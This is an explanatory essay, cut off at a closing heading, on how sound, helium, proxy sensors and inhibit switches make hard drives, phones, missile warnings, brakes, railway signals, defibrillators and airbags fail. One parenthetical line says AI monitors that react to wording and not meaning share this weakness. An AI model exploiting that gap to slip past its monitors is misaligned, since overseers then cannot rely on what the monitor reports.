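Sound can disturb a device without leaving anything behind in it. How much it does so depends heavily on its frequency, because most solid parts have frequencies at which they vibrate easily. The simplest example is a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. If someone pulls the mass a distance *x* from its resting place, the spring pulls it back with a force *kx*. When the mass swings freely at a frequency *f*, its acceleration is (2π*f*)²*x*. Force equals mass times acceleration, so *kx* = *m*(2π*f*)²*x*, which gives

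*f* = (1/2π)√(*k*/*m*).

This is the natural frequency. A stiffer spring raises it and a heavier mass lowers it.

A tone at the natural frequency pushes the mass each time it is already moving in the direction of the push. The swings grow until friction removes as much energy in each cycle as the tone supplies. Engineers describe the friction with a damping ratio, ζ, which is small for a part that rings for a long time, like a bell. If a tone pushes with a force of strength *F* at *r* times the natural frequency, the mass eventually swings a distance

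*X* = (*F*/*k*) / √[(1 − *r*²)² + (2ζ*r*)²].

At the natural frequency, *r* is 1, so the first term under the root is zero and *X* is 1/(2ζ) times the distance a steady push of the same strength would move the mass.

The platters of a hard drive, the spinning disks that hold the data, have very little damping. Dutta (2017), in *Performance of Hard Disk Drives in High Noise Environments*, measured a damping ratio of 0.12% for one of a platter's natural frequencies, at 1,811 hertz. By the formula, a tone at that frequency moves the platter about 417 times as far as a steady push would, while a tone at half that frequency moves it only 1.3 times as far. Every 20 decibels (dB) multiplies a sound's pressure by ten, so the difference, a factor of about 310, corresponds to about 50 dB. A tone about as loud as a vacuum cleaner (80 dB) at the platter's natural frequency would therefore move it as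 far as a painfully loud tone (130 dB) at half that frequency, if both tones push on it equally well.

Changing the mass of a part changes its natural frequency. When Dutta attached a small sensor to the platter to take measurements, the frequency dropped, so he had to use a microphone instead. The way a part is mounted also changes its natural frequency, because mounting affects the stiffness. A drive tested on a bench may therefore respond to different tones once it is in a rack.

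### What noise does to a hard drive

A hard drive stores data in narrow circular tracks, and a head on a thin arm has to stay over the right track to read or write. Two IBM engineers quoted in Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center for 10 Hours* wrote that the drive stops reading and writing if the head strays by more than a millionth of an inch (about 25 nanometres). Older drives had more space between their tracks, which probably explains why this problem went unnoticed for so long.

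Dutta tested 14 drives in a soundproof chamber at Michigan Technological University, with support from Tyco, a maker of fire-suppression systems. Speakers played noise in one narrow band of frequencies at a time, starting at 80 dB and rising in steps of 5 dB until the drive's read or write speed had halved or the noise had reached 130 dB. Once the speed fell below half, it usually collapsed.

The laptop drives were the most easily disturbed, some at only 85 dB. One of the larger drives slowed to half speed at 105 dB in the bands around 4,000 and 5,000 hertz, but the same slowdown took 125 dB between 500 and 800 hertz. One drive was affected at 20,000 hertz by the quietest noise in the test. Few adults can hear that frequency, so a technician standing next to the drive might not notice anything wrong.

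Resonance is a good explanation for these differences, but the evidence is incomplete. Dutta opened one drive, tapped a platter with a tiny hammer and found six strong natural frequencies between 1,082 and 7,761 hertz. The drive had slowed in the noise bands that contained five of them, but not appreciably in the band that contained the sixth, near 3,000 hertz. Above 615 hertz, the hammer could not excite the arm that carries the head. The arm may have natural frequencies in the same range as the platter's, and these could have caused some of the slowing.

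Most of the drives recovered when the noise stopped. A few got slower after repeated tests, and some suddenly became much faster and then failed permanently on the next run. Dutta observed these failures incidentally and did not study them separately.

### The fire-system test at ING

On 10 September 2016, ING Bank's customers in Romania could not use their cards, cash machines or online banking after a planned test of the fire-suppression system at the bank's data centre in Bucharest. The test released Inergen, a mixture of gases that puts out fires by reducing the oxygen in the air. Data centres use such gases because they do not harm electronics chemically. In a statement reported in *Business Review* (Posirca, 2016), the bank said the release had "severely and unexpectedly impacted" several servers and the data storage system.

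The trouble began at about 1 p.m. Online banking returned at 9:15 p.m. and card payments at 11 p.m. ING had a backup data centre nearby, but starting it took longer than in the regular tests, partly because staff first made an extra copy of the database. The bank could not warn its customers promptly because its website, text messages and email were also down.

The bank's statement establishes that the gas release caused the damage, but not that noise was the reason. Motherboard reported that the sound had made dozens of drives fail, relying partly on unnamed sources. One of them said the noise had exceeded the 130 dB that the bank's equipment could measure. In BBC News' *Fire drill knocks ING bank's data centre offline*, the bank's spokeswoman could not confirm the role of noise. She told Motherboard that the test had gone as designed, but people familiar with the system said the pressure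 had been higher than expected.

Noise is still the most likely cause. Dutta reports that such a discharge produces between 90 dB and more than 130 dB, spread over the frequencies that slowed the drives in his tests. He also reports that Siemens, which sells fire-suppression systems, investigated the rise in air pressure and the change in temperature during a discharge and found that neither affected the drives.

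If so, the sound of the fire system damaged the equipment the system was meant to protect. The noise comes from the gas nozzles and from the sirens that warn people to leave the room. An accidental discharge is just as loud as one in a real fire. Uptime Institute's *Fight Data Center Fires Using Good Old H2O* (2018) states that accidental discharges happen three times as often as fires in data centres. The paper argues for using water instead of gas, so it isn't neutral, but it also cites a data centre operator whose customers' drives were damaged by an accidental discharge.

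Quieter nozzles reduce the problem at its source. Siemens' *Solutions for critical data* advertises one that lowers the noise and shifts its frequency away from the range that disturbs drives most. According to a company release published by idw, a German science news service, the nozzle keeps the noise below 100 dB, and damage to drives starts at 110 dB. Dutta's results suggest that 100 dB is still too loud for some drives, because a few slowed to half speed at 85 or 90 dB. Pointing the nozzles away from the racks also helps. Solid-state drives avoid the problem because they have no platters or heads.

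### Helium in a sealed clock

Many motion sensors, including those that detect crashes for airbags, contain a tiny mass on silicon springs and measure how far it moves. A mass of one microgram on springs with a stiffness of one newton per metre has a natural frequency of about 5,000 hertz, well within the range of human hearing. Loud sound at that frequency could make the mass resonate, so that the sensor registers movement while the device is still. Designers can reduce the effect by leaving gas around the mass to damp it.

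A processor carries out its instructions in step with a clock, which relies on a part that vibrates at a fixed frequency, often a quartz crystal and sometimes a sliver of silicon. Gas would damp the silicon's vibration, so manufacturers seal it in a tiny cavity with almost no air. The seal keeps out nitrogen and oxygen, but helium atoms are small enough to pass slowly through some sealing materials, such as silicon dioxide. Helium in the cavity damps the vibration and can shift its frequency. If the clock's circuit can no longer keep the vibration going, the processor stops.

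This is the likely explanation for an incident at a Morris Hospital facility in Illinois on 8 October 2018. Staff reported that their phones had stopped working while engineers were installing an MRI scanner, which uses a powerful magnet to image the body. *MRI Installation Slip Disables Hospital iOS Devices* (Healthcare IT Today, 2018) quotes a post about the failures by the hospital's IT administrator. About 40 people were affected, and all of the disabled devices were iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches. Many did not respond even when the administrator plugged them in.

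An MRI installation at an Illinois hospital disabled iPhones, but Android phones and other computers in the building kept working, which made the scanner's magnet a less likely cause. A hospital spokesperson said the likely cause was helium released during the installation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How an MRI installation disabled iPhones at an Illinois facility*. Liquid helium cools the magnet, and a vent should carry the evaporated gas outdoors. Healthcare Facilities Today's *An MRI installation disabled a hospital's iPhones* reports that a leak let the gas into other parts of the building.

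Some of the phones later started working again, which fits the helium explanation because the gas can seep back out of the cavity. Helium could also explain why only one company's devices failed, if they used silicon clocks and the others used quartz. AuntMinnie's *2nd MRI center reports problems with Apple devices* describes a similar case in Delaware, where phones at a scanning centre failed permanently although the centre knew of no helium leak. Only newer models with wireless charging failed there, so the cause may have been different.

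A seal that works in ordinary air can fail in a helium leak because each gas moves towards the side where there is less of it, whatever the total pressure. Air normally contains about five parts per million of helium, so a leak that raised this to 1% would push helium into the cavity about 2,000 times as hard. An alarm with the same kind of clock as the phone could stop in the same way.

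## The right sensor reading the wrong cause

Helium stopped the phones by getting into a part that isn't a sensor. Other mechanisms go wrong even though every part, including the sensor, works as designed. This can happen because most protective mechanisms measure something that usually accompanies danger and is easier to detect, rather than the danger itself. For example, a missile-warning radar measures echoes, and an airliner's computers detect a landing partly by how far the plane's weight has compressed the landing gear.

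A stand-in opens an unintended input channel in two ways. Something harmless can produce it, as steam did when it opened the sprinklers at Oyster Creek, or something ordinary can hide it while the danger is present. (AI monitors that react to the wording of a text and not its meaning have a similar weakness.)

### The Moon over Thule

Around 1960 the United States was setting up a chain of radar stations to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* says the chain was meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning before impact. On 5 October 1960 the first station, at Thule in Greenland, reported a missile attack to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, but its radar had picked up the rising Moon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* points out that the radar had correctly detected something big coming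 over the horizon where a Soviet attack would have appeared.

The Moon is far beyond the range of any missile, so its distance should have given it away. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a radio pulse. Radio waves travel 300,000 kilometres a second and have to go out and back, so each second of delay means 150,000 kilometres of distance. A radar that sends 25 pulses a second has time to receive echoes from up to 6,000 kilometres away before the next pulse goes out. If the Moon is 386,000 kilometres away, its echo returns after about 2.6 seconds, when the radar has already sent 64 more pulses. A receiver that matches the echo to the latest pulse will place the Moon at

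386,000 − 64 × 6,000 = 2,000 kilometres,

which is a believable distance for a missile. These figures are only an illustration, but an error of this kind would explain the alarm.

Changing the pulse rate exposes the error. At 30 pulses a second the limit is 5,000 kilometres, so the Moon's apparent distance would jump to 1,000 kilometres, while a missile at 2,000 kilometres would still appear at 2,000. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, scientists had a reliable solution within a few weeks.

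*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a once top-secret study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, covers the false alarm. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, also traces the warning to "echoes from the moon".

How people responded is much less certain. In some accounts the staff calmly checked the system, and in others they came close to panic. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of apparent missiles and a maximum alert at NORAD. A passage in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, taken from a popular book, adds that aircraft were scrambled and missiles fuelled. It also calls the radar White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska, so its other details deserve little trust.

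### Sunlight and five missiles

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled the launch of an American missile, then four more. The satellites were designed to detect infrared light from rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the control centre, judged that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived.

The usual explanation is that one satellite, Cosmos 1382, detected sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds. A technical analysis on armscontrol.ru explains how this could look like a launch. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the Sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected far more light towards the sensor, like a mirror. The satellite's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere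 would absorb unwanted sunlight, but in this alignment that angle made the problem worse.

The alarm came three days after the equinox, which supports this explanation, but the analysis describes its own account as speculation. It adds that the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic the following year. That would make sense if sunlight was the cause, because a reflection aimed at one satellite misses another in a different place. A history hosted by the National Security Archive relies on *The Washington Post* for the sunlight explanation. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database says programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such signals.

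According to Physics Today's summary of his later testimony, Petrov expected a real attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five, and he doubted the satellite system. His third reason was that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This can only have confirmed a judgement he had already made, because the radar could not have detected real missiles until they rose above the horizon some minutes later.

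### One real alarm in a thousand

Petrov's doubt was reasonable for a further reason, which is how rarely anyone launches a nuclear attack. Suppose that real attacks come once in 1,000 years, that the warning system detects every one of them, and that something harmless sets it off once a year. In 1,000 years the operators would receive about 1,001 alarms, and only one would be real. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore

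1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%.

The system in this example never misses an attack and gives only one false alarm a year, yet almost every alarm is false. Reducing the false alarms to one every ten years would raise the probability that an alarm is real to only about 1%. The rates are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of attacks, but the result will be similar for any danger much rarer than the harmless things that resemble it.

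Some false alarms have nothing to do with the sensor. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes one from 9 November 1979, when NORAD reported a Soviet attack. President Carter's national security adviser was about to phone him when the warning proved false. The apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system.

In the example, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 1,000 times out of 1,001. Each false alarm would reinforce the habit, and nothing in ordinary experience would correct it before a real attack. The operator's doubt is justified, so punishing operators for it would not solve the problem. They need some way to tell a real alarm from a false one, and Petrov had only his idea of what an attack should look like. If the United States had launched five missiles, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

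### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking applies a vehicle's brakes when a collision seems imminent. Its sensors, usually a radar, a camera or both, estimate the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before impact. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a gap of 40 metres closes in two seconds. The system detects obstacles from radar echoes or patterns in an image, and a metal sign or a dark shadow might produce similar ones.

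The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several car models after drivers reported that their cars had braked suddenly on their own with nothing in the way. An investigation starts as a preliminary evaluation and can become an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports of a crash | Stage |
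|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | almost 3 million | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47, from all sources | Engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | about 295,000 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis since October 2025 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (cruise control) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |

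As of early October 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed any of the three engineering analyses. None has yet established that the vehicles have a defect, and most of the reports are drivers' own accounts.

In NHTSA's truck investigation, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), three versions of the Detroit Assurance braking system had similar failure rates, while a rival system, Wabco OnGuard, had a much lower rate of claims on the same truck models. If drivers had misunderstood emergency braking, the two makes should have drawn similar complaints, unless different kinds of fleet bought them. The manufacturer, Daimler Trucks, told NHTSA that nearly all the false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about five miles an hour. One of the reports mentions a death, although the same document counts no fatalities.

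Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system and its limits, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had told them it was normal. Both replies would be expected if the trigger was at a particular place on the road, because it would be absent from the workshop and the car would have no broken part. In a complaint published as vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026), one owner reported that a 2021 Accord braked at two places in town where a bridge cast a dark shadow on the road. Nobody seems to have verified the report, but a trigger that stays in one place would be easy to test. Engineers call a circumstance like the shadow a triggering condition.

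In April 2026 a US jury found for Honda in a lawsuit over the braking of the CR-V and Accord. According to the Miami Herald (2026), some owners in the case said they had stopped driving their cars, although they could have switched the system off with a button. Three months later, Honda offered new software for some of these cars and told dealers that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" because of programming issues (*Product Update*, 2026). Within a week it replaced the bulletin with one that described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience". Neither version names anything that sets off the brakes. The update covers Accords only up to the 2020 model year, so it would not help the owner who complained about the bridge.

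NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) distinguishes Tesla's "phantom braking" from failures of emergency braking, although people often cite it as one. The complaints concerned cars that slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour while adaptive cruise control was on. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This would fit with shadows being the cause, because a shadow produces no radar echo. Tesla also changed its software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case because it found no collisions and little danger, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

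The number of reports is a poor measure of how often the braking happens. NHTSA noted that complaints about Tesla rose when the investigation and a recall were in the news. There was about one report for every 27 of the Teslas and one for every 720 of the trucks, but the difference may partly reflect publicity and how each company collects complaints.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

An ordinary event can also keep a safety system from detecting the stand-in signal it needs to act. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw. One pilot and one passenger died. According to the official accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the aircraft's touchdown-detection logic delayed its braking.

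An A320 has three main ways to slow down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Raising the spoilers or reversing the engines in flight could cause a crash, so the aircraft locked both until its sensors showed that it was on the ground.

- The ground spoilers needed either compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs or wheels turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h) on both legs.
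- The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both legs.
- The wheel brakes did not depend on the shock absorbers, but the wheels on both legs had to be turning fast enough.

Every condition required both landing gear legs, and the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. They had heard a warning of windshear, a sudden change of wind, so they were flying about 20 knots faster than normal. They also leaned the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first. The following sequence is from the flight recorder.

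| Seconds after right wheels touched | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main wheels touch the runway |
| 4 | 1,113 | Reverser levers at full, with no effect |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main wheels touch, releasing the lock |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully raised |
| about 13 | 1,830 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
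| 34 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes as soon as the right wheels touched down and asked his colleague for help when the brakes did nothing. The crew believed from the bump that both landing gear legs were on the ground.

The left leg took nine seconds because the aircraft was still moving fast enough for its wings to hold it up. Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6.3 tonnes to compress, so the two legs together had to carry 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the aircraft's weight. The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because the left wheels were off the ground. After touching down, they needed about four more seconds to turn fast enough for the brakes, probably because they were slipping on the water.

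Based on a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, flight 2904 might just have stopped in time without the delay. An aircraft that slows at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Between the left wheels' touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.9 metres per second every second. Had it slowed at that rate from the moment the right wheels touched, at 87.5 metres per second, it would have needed about 2,010 metres, and 2,030 metres of runway remained. However, the brakes would have gripped less well while the wings were still carrying so much of the weight.

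This estimate fits the report's conclusion, which treats the crew's decisions as the main cause. The crew landed with a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, touched down late and did not abandon the landing while they still could. The braking logic then removed the little margin they had left. Neither the pilots' training nor their manuals seem to have prepared them for a landing in which adding speed and banking into the wind, the technique that looked safest, kept the braking systems disabled.

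### Trains that the rails do not detect

Many railways detect trains by passing a small electric current through the rails. A power supply at one end of a section of track feeds the two rails, and a relay, an electrically operated switch, connects them at the other end. The current holds the relay in its "clear" position. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the rails and divert most of the current away from the relay, which releases and turns the signals red. Engineers call this diversion a shunt. Crossing warnings use the same contact between wheels and rails to start their lights and barriers.

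The arrangement is safe in most breakdowns. A broken rail, a cut wire or a failed power supply stops the current, so the section appears occupied and trains halt. But rust or a film of crushed leaves between wheel and rail stops the train from diverting the current, so an occupied section appears empty.

A simple circuit shows how this happens. Let a 1-volt supply feed the rails through a resistance of 1 ohm, and let the relay also have a resistance of 1 ohm. If the train connects the rails with a resistance of *r* ohms, the voltage at the relay is

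*V* = *r*/(1 + 2*r*).

With no train, *r* is infinite and the relay gets half a volt. Suppose it drops out below 0.2 volts, which requires *r* to be less than a third of an ohm. Clean steel easily achieves that. But if dirt gives each axle a resistance of 8 ohms, whether the relay drops out depends on the number of axles, because they conduct in parallel and *n* axles have a combined resistance of 8/*n* ohms. A train with 20 axles gives 0.4 ohms and 0.22 volts, so the track appears empty. A train with 32 axles gives 0.25 ohms and 0.17 volts, so the relay drops out.

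The US Federal Railroad Administration issued *Safety Bulletin 2025-05* in December 2025 after a fatal accident at a crossing. The bulletin lists a low number of axles among the causes of "loss of shunt", along with leaves, rust and other things that spoil the contact between wheels and rails. It reminds railways to follow their rules for preventing the problem.

One such rule governs Amtrak's trains between Chicago and Carbondale, Illinois. Canadian National, which owns the line, requires at least seven Superliners, which are heavy double-deck carriages, for the trains to run at 79 miles an hour. Seven Superliners and a four-axle locomotive have 32 axles. In *Seeking answers on ‘loss of shunt’*, a special report in the US railway magazine Trains, Canadian National blames the small area of contact between passenger wheels and the rail, and short, light trains. It offered lower speeds at crossings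 as the alternative, since a slower train leaves more time for a late warning to work.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Trains' *FRA* reports that years of investigation have not quantified why some routes have many of these failures. Amtrak therefore has to run trains that may be longer than necessary, without knowing how much safety each extra carriage adds.

Amtrak has asked the Federal Railroad Administration to let it fit its locomotives with antennas that would make the shunt more reliable. Each would hang less than 2.5 inches above the rail and send a current of 2 to 4 amps into it, alternating 165,000 times a second. If this works, the weight and type of the carriages will no longer matter. Federal rules allow almost no equipment to hang that low, so Amtrak needs a waiver, and Trains magazine reported that the installation was not imminent.

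### A second measurement and its price

Engineers usually correct for a misleading proxy by adding a second measurement of a different kind. Sunlight reflected off clouds can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. A second infrared satellite in the same position would not help because it would detect the same reflection, just as three identical flame detectors all respond to the same welding arc.

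In the example of one real alarm in about 1,000, suppose radar confirms 95% of real attacks and 1% of the satellites' false alarms. Over 1,000 years it would confirm ten false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real attacks. A confirmed alarm would then have about a 9% chance of being real, nearly 90 times as much as before. But operators who waited for confirmation would dismiss one real attack in 20.

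American warning satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive, and the Arctic radars gave at least 15. Waiting for the radars to confirm a satellite warning could therefore take 10 to 15 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that a president would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide whether to launch.

At Warsaw the second measurement came from the other landing gear leg. Requiring both legs makes it less likely that one faulty switch will release the spoilers in flight, but it delayed them by nine seconds on the runway. A looser rule is also risky, because landing gear can bounce. Airbus describes a later event in which the left leg bounced and, because of a slight difference in timing, one engine's computer registered the aircraft as on the ground while the other's registered it as in the air. As a result, the reverser doors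 on one engine stayed open.

A car that brakes only when radar and camera agree will ignore most shadows, but it may also fail to brake for a pedestrian the camera can't detect in the dark. Braking when either sensor detects something avoids that problem but brings back the false alarms. As a compromise, the designer can have the car sound a warning when one sensor detects something and brake hard only when both do.

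Railways can avoid loss of shunt by using axle counters, which detect each wheel magnetically as it enters and leaves a section. Axle counters do not rely on a current through the rails, so rust and leaves have little effect on them, but they also cannot detect a broken rail, which a track circuit often can.

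## Switches that silence a safety system, and the ordinary things that move them

An axle counter or a second sensor can improve what a safety system detects, but neither helps if something has switched the system off. An inhibit input is a control that silences or suspends a mechanism. Examples include a wave of the arm at a smoke alarm, a magnet held over an implanted defibrillator, and the ignition key of a car. People hurrying about can accidentally trigger the first, a phone the second, and a pothole the third.

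### Why designers build them in

Switching a safety system off temporarily is safer than having it act at the wrong moment or having someone remove it for good. Burnt toast sets off smoke alarms, and someone who can't silence one may take out the battery and forget to put it back. A surgeon's electric scalpel creates electrical noise that can register on a defibrillator as a dangerous heart rhythm, so staff suspend the defibrillator's shocks during the operation. A mechanic working behind a dashboard needs to know that the airbag won't inflate.

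People often have to use an inhibit input in a hurry and without tools, so designers make it easy to operate, which also makes it easy to operate by accident. The mechanism detects a movement, a magnetic field or the position of a switch, but not who caused it or why. Anything that produces the same signal therefore has the same effect as a person's decision to silence the system.

Accidental silencing is harder to notice than a false alarm, because a silenced smoke alarm looks like a working one until there is a fire.

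### The wave that silenced a smoke alarm

Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, went on sale in the United States in November 2013. Its Nest Wave feature let people temporarily silence some alerts by waving an arm vigorously near the unit. In May 2014 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of all the alarms sold, about 440,000. According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), activity near the alarm during a fire could prevent it from sounding immediately. Nest Labs, the maker, had received no reports of incidents, injuries or damage.

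People in a fire jump up, run past the alarm and flap at the smoke, and these movements might set off such a feature. The danger depends on how often the alarm is silent during a fire, which can be very different from how often it is silent in general. Suppose ordinary movements silence an alarm for ten minutes a month. If fires were unrelated to those movements, the alarm would be silent at the start of about one fire in 4,300. If people's reactions to a fire silence it one time in 50, late alarms will be over 80 times as common. Anyone waving at smoke presumably knows about the fire already, so people asleep in other rooms would be most at risk.

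The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If one home in 400 has a fire each year, 440,000 alarms installed for three months each will have been through about 275 fires. If the alarm sounded late in one fire in 50, there would be five or six late alarms, and probably nobody would trace the delay to a wave of the arm. These rates are assumptions, but they show why it made sense to recall the alarms before anyone was hurt.

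### A phone against the chest

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it if the rhythm becomes dangerously fast. Doctors sometimes need to stop the shocks without surgery, for example when the device has misread a harmless rhythm, so the implant contains a switch that responds to a magnet held over the chest. While the magnet is there, the defibrillator gives no shocks, though it continues to pace the heart if it has that function. A pacemaker has a similar switch, but a magnet makes it pace at a fixed rate instead of stopping it. This helps when electrical noise would otherwise make the pacemaker withhold its pulses.

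Apple's iPhone 12 series, launched in 2020, has a ring of 18 magnets in the back to line the phone up with a wireless charger. Gurjit Singh, a cardiologist in Detroit, and his colleagues passed one of the phones over the chest of a patient with an implanted defibrillator. The defibrillator suspended its shocks, then returned to normal as soon as they took the phone away. According to Henry Ford Health's *Henry Ford Cardiologists Find Apple iPhone 12 Magnet Deactivates Implantable Cardiac Devices* (2021), the doctors had assumed that a phone's magnet would be too weak to do this. Many of these implants were already in patients before the phone existed, so their approval tests could not have included it.

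In *Magnetic field–induced interactions between phones containing magnets and cardiovascular implantable electronic devices* (2021), Lacour, Dang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They slowly moved an iPhone 12 towards the chests of 164 patients in Berlin until the implant responded or the phone touched the skin. The phone triggered the switch in 30 patients, including nine of the 77 who had defibrillators (about 12%). It happened only when the back of the phone faced the skin directly over the implant, and never from more than 4 millimetres away. One member of the team worked for Biotronik, which makes such implants.

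Implants responded more often outside the body, where 33 of the 39 models the team tested reacted to the back of the phone. Tissue keeps an implant farther from the phone, and the field weakens quickly with distance. Patients whose implants lay deeper were much less likely to be affected. An international standard requires the switches not to respond to fields of up to 1 millitesla (mT). The phone's magnets produced 17 mT at 1 millimetre from its back and 1 mT at 17 millimetres.

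Once the switch had responded, the phone could move a little farther away without releasing it. The implant returned to normal when the phone was 6 millimetres from the skin on average, and 10 millimetres in one case. If someone presses a phone to their chest and then lets it rest in a loose pocket, it might therefore keep a defibrillator suspended even when it is too far away to have triggered the switch.

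*Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Magnetic Interference by the iPhone 12* (2022) concludes that the interference isn't clinically relevant. Patel, Whitler and colleagues held the phone over the clothes of 17 patients with defibrillators, for 20 seconds in each of three positions, and found no effect. They mention two earlier studies in which an iPhone 12 Pro Max suspended defibrillators, and a third in which several phones had no effect on any of 12 patients.

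Seventeen patients are too few to support that conclusion. Even if the phone affected 12% of defibrillators through clothing, as it did on bare skin in Berlin, a group of 17 would show no effect about one time in eight. Patel and colleagues also checked the implants before and after holding the phone there, but not during, so they would have missed a brief suspension unless the implant had recorded it. But their result fits a limit of about 4 millimetres, since a shirt and the air under it can easily be that thick. The phone seems to affect some implants on bare skin, but rarely through clothes.

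The share of time that the phone spends in the wrong place is a fair guide to the risk, because a dangerous heart rhythm doesn't bring the phone closer to the chest the way a fire brings people close to a smoke alarm. Suppose a patient lies with a phone on exactly that spot for an hour a day and needs a shock once in five years. The phone would block one shock in 24, or one every 120 years. That is a small risk for one person, but 12,000 people with the same habit would have about 100 blocked shocks a year.

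Apple and Singh advised patients to keep the phone at least 6 inches (15 centimetres) from the implant. Lacour and colleagues thought it enough to tell them not to put it directly on the skin over the implant. Six inches is far more than the measurements require, but keeping that distance is almost no trouble for patients, and it is easier to judge than a few millimetres.

### The key that switched off the airbags

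General Motors (GM) began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car, in 2004. Its ignition switch had an "off" position, an "accessory" position that powered things like the radio, and a "run" position for driving. The computer that fires the airbags worked only in "run". That is reasonable if the car is always parked when the key is in another position, but the Cobalt's key could turn out of "run" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

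A spring-loaded plunger inside the switch holds the key in place. GM specified that turning the key should take a torque (force times distance from the axis of rotation) of 20 newton-centimetres (N·cm), give or take 5. Delphi, which made the switches, told Congress that most of the original ones it tested measured below 10 N·cm, according to Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*.

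Keys hanging from the ignition produce a torque of their own if their weight is to one side of the axis. For a bunch of 0.1 kilograms hanging 4 centimetres to the side, it is

0.1 × 9.81 × 4 ≈ 3.9 N·cm.

A jolt that makes the keys pull three times as hard raises the torque to about 11.8 N·cm. A switch that met the specification would hold, but most of the original switches would turn.

However, four centimetres is probably too much. GM's *Ignition Switch*, a set of slides from the company's recall deliberations, lists the weight of keys needed to turn the switch, and the figures imply a distance of 1.1 to 1.25 centimetres. At that distance, 0.1 kilograms of keys would need a jolt of eight to nine times gravity to produce 10 N·cm. GM drove a Cadillac over ten kinds of rough surface and kerb, and only a pothole hit at 25 miles an hour produced a jolt that large, reaching 13.1 times gravity.

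The slides also give the weights of a key fob and three types of key, which total 92 grams. At 13.1 times gravity, these would pull as hard as 1.21 kilograms at rest. By GM's figures, 0.94 kilograms is enough to turn a switch that gives way at 10 N·cm, while one at 15 N·cm, the bottom of the specification, needs at least 1.22 kilograms. The pothole would therefore turn the weaker switch and only just fail to turn the one at 15. A 150-gram bunch of keys would turn even a switch at 20 N·cm. These figures are rough because they treat a momentary jolt as a steady pull and because GM measured the jolt in a different car.

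A driver's knee could also turn the key. A push of 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water, produces a torque of 10 N·cm if applied 2 centimetres from the axis. But GM estimated that a large man would have 91 millimetres of clearance between his knee and the key in the Cobalt, compared with 56 in the Chevrolet Malibu. This suggests that the switch's weakness mattered more than its position.

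By late 2013 GM knew of 23 crashes of the Cobalt and its sister models in which the front airbags had allegedly failed to inflate. All of the cars had left the road, and many had gone over rough ground or hit something small before the main impact. Those bumps may have turned the key, switching off the engine and the airbags just before the airbags were needed. On an ordinary road, a driver whose engine stops will notice and restart it, so the airbags are off for only a tiny share of the time. That share is almost useless for estimating how often they fail in a crash, because the rough ground a car crosses before crashing can also switch them off.

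### Why the engineers called it a stalling problem

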